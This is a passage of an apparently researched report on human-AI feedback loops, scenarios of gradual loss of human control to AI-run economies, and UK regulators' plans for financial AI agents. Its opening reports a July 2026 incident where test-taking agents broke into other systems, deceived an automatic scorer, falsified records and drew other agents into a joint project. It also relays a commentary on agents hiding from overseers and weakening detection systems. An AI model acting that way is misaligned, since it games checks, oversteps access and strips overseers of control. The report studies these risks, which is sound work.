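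Ordinary safeguards seem to help a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is reassuring for a single agent but less so for a large population. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten, and the July board began with one agent's request for help. (The 5% is invented.)

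### Outlier or warning

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also describes the incident as a warning shot for the world. Both descriptions can be right if this combination was rare in July but becomes common as companies run more agents for longer.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, gave a milder interpretation in an interview with Fortune (2026) before the other accounts came out. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was rather cautiously exploring what it could do. The later evidence supports his view that there was no malice, since the agents were trying to pass a test and apparently didn't want to harm Hugging Face, but it doesn't support his description of a single agent exploring cautiously.

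Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic in a personal commentary. She compares the incident with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She feels that July was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI.

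"More than half of the way" is a subjective judgement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. Her scenario also requires agents that hide from people. In July the agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid human attention. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have used the same methods on people. About 7% of the records that the human investigators had to rely on contain entries that agents had falsified in small experiments. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alarm went off, so a future group of agents would have a better chance of lasting if it didn't set off the alarm.

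## Experiments on people and AI systems that learn from each other

OpenAI changed its monitoring because of what its agents did in July, and agents that train under the new monitoring may adapt to it in turn. Sellers and buying agents could adapt to each other in the same way. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes such co-evolution as a loop in which people's choices become a model's training data and the model's suggestions influence people's next choices. To measure the whole loop, researchers need to know what the model suggested, how people reacted, and how the model changed after training on those reactions. The paper found that even the few studies of the whole loop lacked some of this information, mainly because platforms don't share it.

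### A small error that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied one cycle of such a loop in the laboratory. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

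The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new groups as "more sad". Another 50 people then did the task, but after giving their own answer, they saw the model's and could change theirs. In a parallel chain, people took the model's place.

| Share of "more sad" answers (correct: 50%) | Chain with a model | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
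| First 50 people, judging alone | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Model or people that learned from those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants before they saw others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same participants while they saw others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers participants gave before seeing the other answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it. With the model, the share climbed to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The average rise was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large effect. In the chain of people, the change was small enough that it could have been chance.

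Part of the reason was that participants believed the answers came from an AI. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the model's answers came from a person, the share reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%, although the same kind of answers had no clear effect when participants were told they came from people.

The model enlarged the error because people's answers were inconsistent, matching the truth only 63% of the time. A model that cannot find a reliable pattern can still score well by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot showed this with random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The model answered "more sad" every time, which was the best strategy because it was right 53% of the time. When they used correct labels and switched only 3% of them, the model's bias stayed at 3%.

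In another experiment, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Some looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. These participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterward. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

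Glickman and Sharot never retrained the model on the last group's answers, so their main experiment shows a chain rather than a complete loop. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. People working alone lost their initial bias with practice. If people who had worked with the model recovered as quickly once it was gone, the bias would be far from entrenched.

### When retraining settles down

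Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the mathematics of the complete loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce while the model is in use. Retraining then follows this rule:

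new θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(old θ)

The loss is whatever measure of error the developer trains the model to reduce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the final model by at most ε × β / γ. If that product is 1 or more, the process is not guaranteed to settle.

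In a one-variable version of the bank's problem, θ is the forecast default rate for a group of customers. Suppose 4% would default even at the lowest interest rate, and a higher forecast raises the interest rate and so causes more defaults:

default rate = 4% + ε × forecast

The bank trains its model to minimise squared error, for which γ / β is 1. The best new forecast is therefore simply the latest default rate. (The figures are invented.)

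| Number of retrainings | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| 8 | 8.0% | 83.2% |

When ε is 0.5, the forecast settles at 4% / (1 − 0.5), or 8%. When ε is 1.2, the bank's forecast keeps rising until it reaches 100%, and every customer defaults.

Retraining can also make forecasts swing back and forth forever. If an app forecasts a traffic jam and all drivers avoid the road, the road stays empty. The retrained app then forecasts an empty road, and everyone takes it. These sudden switches break the condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can change everybody's behaviour at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such switches as common in practice.

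### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. The bank's 8% default forecast is stable and correct on average, but the bank's interest rates cause half of the defaults. The forecast also doesn't minimize the bank's own measure of error. The average squared error is about 0.074 at 8%, but would be only 0.04 if the bank always forecast zero, because fewer customers would default and outcomes would be easier to predict.

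Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that retraining can even settle on the worst model available. Their example works for a bookshop that uses software to decide how many of its eight shelves to give to poetry. With *s* shelves and a demand of *d*, the weekly profit in hundreds of euros is

*s* × *d* − *s*² / 2

The second term is the cost of displacing other books. Customers buy more poetry if they see more of it, so *d* = 0.75 × *s*. The software, however, treats the latest demand as fixed, in which case the best choice is *s* = *d*.

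| Month | Shelves | Profit the software predicted | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement when measured on the latest data, but it makes the shop poorer. Eventually the shop sells no poetry and makes no profit from it, and the software has no data to support bringing poetry back.

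Accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's forecasts can match the outcomes in every group a tester checks even when its performative risk (its average loss on the data it produces) is as high as possible. To find a better model, a developer has to estimate how people would respond to models not yet in use, for example by deliberately varying the forecasts.

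### Counting the same evidence twice

A stable point is more worrying if it is a false belief that a whole population shares. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots and their users could settle on such a belief by repeating each other's opinions.

In their model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, tells the AI system their overall estimate, and hears its combined estimate. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

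The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each person's report and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI system's estimate, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. Old evidence counts 21% more each time it travels from the people to the AI system and back, so after 20 round trips it counts about 45 times as much as it did at first. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon hardly matter, and any early error becomes permanent. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, old evidence fades, and everybody eventually finds the right number.

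The result that makes lock-in look almost inevitable, at weights of only 0.11, depends on the AI system adding up all the reports as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, each of the 100 reports would have a weight of 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that their model leaves out forces such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions.

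They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, playing people with different opinions on topics from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people updated their own after reading the summary. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can erase most disagreement among language models, which also form conventions in the naming game. It is much weaker evidence about people, who have other sources of information and may ignore the expert. The simulated people also never received new facts that could have contradicted the group.

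### Falling diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from actual users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion and measured how closely related two randomly chosen concepts were. If chatbots narrow their users' thinking, the users' messages should become less varied, especially after a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

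Overall, diversity in these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When new versions were released, however, diversity turned downwards at all three dates for which there were data. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change did not come from different people joining. Diversity in this group fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

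Qiu and colleagues say they are unsure why the drops occurred, and call the evidence early-stage. A new version may lead people to use the chatbot for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their beliefs. The data also can't show whether OpenAI trained the new versions on opinions that earlier versions had influenced, as the theory's feedback loop requires. Even a real loss of diversity would not mean that people had adopted false beliefs, since people also agree more when they learn something true.

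Working with AI can also make people's language more varied. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared mixed groups with groups made up only of people or only of AI agents. Both people and agents used a wider range of words in the mixed groups. The agents also performed better in mixed groups, while people performed about as well as they did without AI. The agents changed their behaviour in response to the other players without being retrained, so the experiment provides little evidence about how repeated training would affect this variety.

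### Restaurants that lose their customers

Co-evolution can also change a city's economy. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of apps that suggest where to eat in Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. The simulation used phone location data to recreate the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area. On each food trip, a resident either followed a suggestion or went where the real person had gone. For about three simulated years, the software retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

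At least a fifth of the restaurants and other food venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents, whichever of the four main recommendation methods the app used. The researchers repeated the simulation with software that trained only once, and found that retraining accounted for more than half of the loss. As in the bookshop, a place that drops out of the recent data gets no more recommendations. The losses were concentrated in less active, lower-income neighbourhoods.

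The apps also affected whom people met. The method that best predicted people's past visits left them 15% to 21% more segregated by income than they really are. A company that chose its software by the usual accuracy test would therefore choose the method with the worst social effect. The test can't detect that effect because it uses visits that the software did not influence.

When Weng and colleagues changed the ranking slightly to move less popular places up the list, the number of places without visits fell by more than half under every method, and segregation fell under three of the four. Predictions became slightly less accurate, which may deter a company that competes on accuracy.

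The simulation probably misses some of the ways a real city would respond. Residents repeat the same six months of schedules, and their own tastes never change. An empty restaurant can't cut its prices or advertise, which could bring customers back, and it can't close for good, which would make the loss harder to reverse. "No visits" means only that no simulated residents came, so a place in this category may still have other customers.

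### When people and models correct each other

The same kind of loop can reduce errors if the model is accurate. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving from left to right. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants committed to their estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they had learned to judge the dots better. A systematically wrong algorithm made them more biased. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

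The accurate algorithm had the correct answers built in, but a real model often has to learn from people's decisions, which may be wrong and may already reflect its advice. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) studied this with 1,408 participants, who solved puzzles about choosing the most valuable items that fit into a knapsack. At many levels of model quality, people improved on the model's suggestions. If the model learns from the improved solutions, its suggestions get better each round until people can no longer improve them.

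Sühr estimated that this process would stabilize at about 92% of the best possible value. Paying people for better solutions did not noticeably help. The estimate combines results from models of different quality, because the experiment did not retrain one model through all the rounds.

People can correct a model in this way only if they have information that did not come from it. In the puzzle, they can see whether one set of items is worth more than another. A bank never learns whether the customers it turned away would have repaid, so it cannot check those decisions. It could lend to a few of these customers at random to find out, much as random choices help a Q-learning investor discover that it has given up on a good fund.

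Even very simple programs can help people get out of a bad pattern of behavior. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small share of bots that behaved randomly significantly improved coordination among people in a network. An AI system that always agrees with the majority would remove this benefit.

### What faster retraining would change

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that co-evolution is now faster than ever, partly because developers can retrain AI with little or no human oversight. Perdomo and colleagues measure time in retrainings rather than days. After six retrainings, the runaway bank in the example expects more than half of its customers to default. That takes six years if the bank retrains once a year, which gives a supervisor time to notice, but six weeks if it retrains weekly.

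Six weeks is unrealistic for loans, however, because customers take months to fall behind on their payments. A model that retrains before people have responded mostly gets the same data again, so faster retraining speeds up the loop only up to the pace at which people react. Retraining speed should therefore matter much more for news feeds, where people react within seconds, than for lending or education.

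Retraining can also be so fast that people start to plan around it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers write messages that get past it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages only once a week, the spammers move first and have to write messages that will still work after the filter has adapted. Drivers for ride-sharing apps have taken advantage of fast adaptation by logging off together until the software raised fares.

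Zrnic and colleagues prove that the outcome can depend on who moves first, so faster retraining may change where the loop ends as well as how soon. For one common type of model, both the developer and the people the model judges do better if those people move first. The result doesn't cover third parties, such as passengers who pay more when drivers make fares jump.

Direct evidence on the speed of retraining is scarce. Weng and colleagues mainly compare weekly retraining with none, which shows that retraining matters but not whether daily updates would do more harm than monthly ones. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), another simulation of recommendation software, uses monthly retraining, but the two simulations differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. No experiment with people seems to have varied the interval. A platform could run one by retraining its software weekly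 in some cities and monthly in others, but as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, outsiders don't even know how often platforms retrain now.

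## Scenarios of an economy that people can no longer correct

If a company's recommendation software empties a city's restaurants, the company can change the ranking or switch the software off. Some researchers have described futures in which nobody could correct or shut down an economy run largely by AI. No such economy exists, so the credibility of these scenarios depends entirely on the reasoning that links their steps.

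### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contains one of the most detailed of these stories. Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, imagines a network of automated companies that he calls the "production web". The main version of the story goes as follows.

1. Technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Soon it directs the staff itself.
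2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robot factories form a network that needs nothing from outside.
4. The software learns engineering and begins to improve itself. Within a few years software and robots replace the workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages.
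5. Human-run banks are too slow for the network, so it switches to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to follow its business.
6. Goods become very cheap, so courts that judge companies by their benefit to consumers find no harm. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them.
7. People finally agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong aims. By then they depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories.
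8. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In this scenario, which does not involve any program rebelling, each firm roughly tries to produce as much as it can because developers trained its software on whatever made businesses productive. People benefit from this for years.

### A process that continues whoever carries it out

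Critch also tells other versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep the network's business, while regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Governments could stop the network only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

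Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off soon catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

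In the production web, competition keeps automation going, because firms that automate grow and the others have to copy them or shrink. Repairing or closing one company would therefore achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch recommends changing the market's rules and incentives as well as the goals of individual AI systems. He adds that some processes that sustain themselves in this way are useful, such as the routines of organisations that run dangerous technology safely.

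In July 2026, a joint project among OpenAI's agents continued even though its coordinators changed, which is a small example of this problem. But OpenAI owned all the agents and could switch them off, while an economy has no single owner who could do that. The several versions of the production web are weaker evidence because Critch wrote them all. He imagined more than one route to the same ending, but a real economy might not take any of them.

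### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of how people could lose control. It argues that people keep institutions in line in two ways. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that institutions need people's work and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people completely. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

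In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere, and firms would produce for whoever had it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who obey. Rentier states, which live off oil or similar income, depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens' wishes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that profits from AI could have the same effect as oil.

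Ideas and customs have depended on people too, because only people could pass them on. A custom that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas would weaken this limit on harmful customs. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of text can now make even another company's model behave like Sydney. The persona did little harm, but it spread without being of much use to anyone.

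Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because machines outbid them. Only absolute disempowerment resembles how the production web scenario ends.

### How one remedy can create another problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution tries to correct another, as when a state regulates a market, the correction can backfire. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, so the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty but makes citizens more dependent on the state, because they now need the government's money while the government no longer needs their taxes.

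Companies can also use their wealth to influence the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. The example also shows that correction is possible, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. But that took a long time and depended on doctors, voters and officials whom the industry could not replace, and in this scenario AI has replaced many such people.

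### Testing the premises

The argument depends on six premises with very different levels of support.

| Premise | Best support so far | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Rentier states | No |
| AI can do nearly all human work | Forecasts | No, low cost is enough |
| Competition makes firms and states give up control | Plausible incentives of unknown strength | Partly |
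| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively than people | Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high | No, but it helps |
| Failing institutions weaken each other | Lobbying, as by the tobacco industry | No |
| People cannot reverse the result | Scenarios only | Partly |

Dependence on people is not the only reason institutions serve them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments try to please them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the societies in both examples still need most of their people. That is true, but it also means nobody has observed the situation they describe.

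Workers' share of income has survived a century of automation, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will make human work unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may take over the complex tasks too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path from widespread AI use to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford basic necessities. Pensions, benefits or shares in AI companies could prevent that last step by giving people an income without work.

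Competition may also be weaker than the scenarios assume. A reviewer of Critch's essay pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. If so, a firm that keeps human managers might lose a little profit for many years instead of going out of business.

The claim that people would lose control permanently has the least support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions does not in itself disempower people, because they may still be able to overrule or replace the system, and their institutions may still be able to change the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if these options also disappear, and evidence for one step of the process is not evidence for the rest.

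### Where speed matters

If AI worked no faster than people but cost a tenth as much, firms would still replace their workers, and governments would still come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Young people would still avoid training for jobs that AI was about to take over, leaving firms with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate. Most of the drift therefore requires only competition and low costs.

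Slow AI would make it much easier to stay in control, though. Banks could keep up with the network's payments, regulators could read its records, and a board could question each important decision before it took effect. Speed gives firms a reason to remove people from these roles. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 version of the production web by Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, competitive pressure leads firms to automate internally so that they can act faster, and to prefer dealing with other automated firms because those complete deals faster.

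*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop in institutions. Human deliberation seems too slow compared with fast software, so institutions reduce it. People then lose practice at making judgements, which makes further delegation look sensible. The argument is plausible but isn't supported by data.

Even when AI agents decide quickly, the whole process can be slow. The slow production web takes years to form, so people have time to notice it. Oversight would be delayed mostly because people would disagree about whether anything was wrong and because anyone who acted alone would be worse off.

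Critch also describes a much faster version, in which automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days and, in the second year, build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day until it runs out of materials. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. This version is much less plausible than the slow one because it depends on extraordinary advances in manufacturing as well as on fast software.

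### Whether AI advisers would warn their owners

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the most important objection in the discussion below Critch's essay. He asked why the firms' owners would end up with nothing if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems did what the owners wanted. He argued that competition may force a firm to produce and reinvest, but it doesn't determine who benefits in the end. An aligned program running a company would explain the danger to the board and try to reach an agreement with other firms. It would also work as hard to secure drinking water for people as electricity for machines. If it did none of this, it would be misaligned, and the remedy would be better alignment.

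Critch replied that such a program might begin by consulting the board regularly. The consultations would slow the firm down, so the board would ask for fewer, even after the program warned that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all firms to slow down, but none would want to do so alone, and competition law may make it hard for them to agree to slow down together. Christiano answered that a program that keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a typical case of misalignment.

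Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "aligned", but the time consultation takes also matters. Many boards would give up being consulted if each consultation delayed thousands of deals, though few would if they needed only an hour each month to hear a program's strategy explained.

Honest advice could get the two delivery companies in the earlier example to bring their dispatchers back, but only if neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Christiano's objection is therefore strong if firms are merely stuck in a bad equilibrium, but firms that would profit from cheating also need someone to enforce the rules.

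Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought a few governments could force a slowdown, since by his figures the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for over 40% of the world economy. He also thought honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they would die otherwise. Critch feared that each step towards automation would bring an advantage too small to alarm anyone, until the automated part of the economy was too powerful to stop.

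Critch put the chance of such a race to extinction at 10% or more this century. By 2024, according to Kulveit and colleagues, he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements.

Advisers can also cause the loss of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses mathematically how people can lose power through advice alone when the adviser is optimising for something else. This supports Christiano's view that alignment matters, but it also means people can't rely on warnings from an adviser whose aims they haven't checked.

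### What it costs to keep people in charge

Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost too little for competition to eliminate it. He compared an investor who saves 95% of their wealth and spends the rest with others who save 99%. He estimated that the first investor's share of the economy would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

The table shows a simple case in which everyone's wealth doubles each period and most investors then spend 1% of it. The economy grows 10,000-fold in 13 to 14 periods.

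| Part of wealth spent each period | Final wealth compared with the start | Final share of the economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 5% | 5,700 times | 57% |
| 20% | 565 times | 5.7% |
| 50% | Unchanged | 0.01% |

Investors who spend 5% remain influential for a very long time. Those who spend 20% become enormously rich but lose most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against poverty among owners than against a loss of control. It also assumes that the owners keep their property. The table does not cover people who own nothing, who would depend on taxes or charity.

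Owning assets may not keep even the rich in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. A participant in the discussion of Critch's essay pointed out that a high share price is not the same as a benefit to shareholders, since a company can become more valuable while it poisons the air they breathe.

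### Voters and organised resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating people as onlookers. In his view, it considers only feedback that makes the problem worse and neglects organised resistance. New technology has often provoked such resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

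His criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protests and democratic controls but argue that AI could weaken both. A strike has little force if software can do the strikers' work, and a government with automated surveillance and police might stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička's own examples give his case mixed support, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Timing seems to matter most, because workers and voters have much more power to change the rules while firms and governments still need them.

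Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely and would let people compare the results of different rules. But they could encourage the race that Critch describes, in which companies move to the countries with the loosest rules. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect national limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

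### Attempts to measure the loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, but present no measurements of their own:

- the share of national income that AI produces, counted separately from labour and capital
- the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision
- the share of popular books, films and other media that AI creates
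- the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them

Each of these measures could mislead. A company might let AI make most of its decisions and still be able to overrule any of them, while another might require people to sign every decision but give them no time to read what they sign. Good wage figures could also coexist with a growing danger. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

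Sienicki and Sienicki compare how fast AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them are growing, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed scale. Even a widening gap would not prove that control had failed, because existing safeguards might still be strong enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* mentions benchmarks that measure how well AI supports its users' agency. These benchmarks are useful for comparing assistants, but an assistant that helps each user make decisions could still be part of an economy that no longer needs those users.

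A more direct test would check whether an institution can still change course. A company could run its most important operations without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. The costs and failures would show how dependent on AI it had become. If staff could no longer do the work, the company would find out while it might still be able to train or hire people who could.

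## Central banks' plans for AI agents in finance

One measure that Kulveit and colleagues proposed is the share of decisions that firms leave to AI, and British regulators already collect something close to it. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave in markets and treat customers, published their fourth survey of AI in finance.

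### What financial firms let agents do

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a briefing for lawyers, reports that 86% of the 196 firms that replied used AI. The figures on agents come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) breaks those figures down by how much the agents may do alone. The last column applies the percentages to the 105 firms.

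| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within set limits | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The rows overlap because one firm can run many kinds of agent. Two firms is very few, but the survey counts each firm once, whether it is a huge bank or a small insurer. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the ten largest respondents had 62% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.

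"Acting within limits" also covers much harmless work, such as helping programmers or answering customers. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This is the most reassuring figure in the survey, because agents could move a market or drain a bank mainly through trades and payments. But it covers only the firms' own agents, and customers' agents can move money too.

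According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such suppliers, and the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of cloud relationships. Only a minority of firms had tested how they would leave a supplier. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns about firms' heavy reliance on a few providers. The experiment with 30 copies of one language model suggests that agents sharing a model don't always make the same decision, but an outage at a shared supplier would still stop many firms' agents at once.

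### How the Bank of England's position changed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, published a report on AI in April 2025. According to *BoE*, a note on the report by the law firm CMS, the committee was looking at AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

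Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected this on its behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations to study herding.

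In *Agents of change*, a speech in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide brake that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a collapse. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for less risky work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

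CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* took Breeden's speech as a sign that the Bank wanted special rules for AI, but she said only that finance might need more sophisticated governance. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech on AI agents that did not call for new regulation. Legal 500 notes that this matches recent comments by Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor.

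The FPC gave its own assessment on 26 November. According to Business Quarter, it found that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, but wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. It also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals and price movements even if each worked as intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Its summary doesn't name any incidents, but the one at OpenAI in July fits the description.

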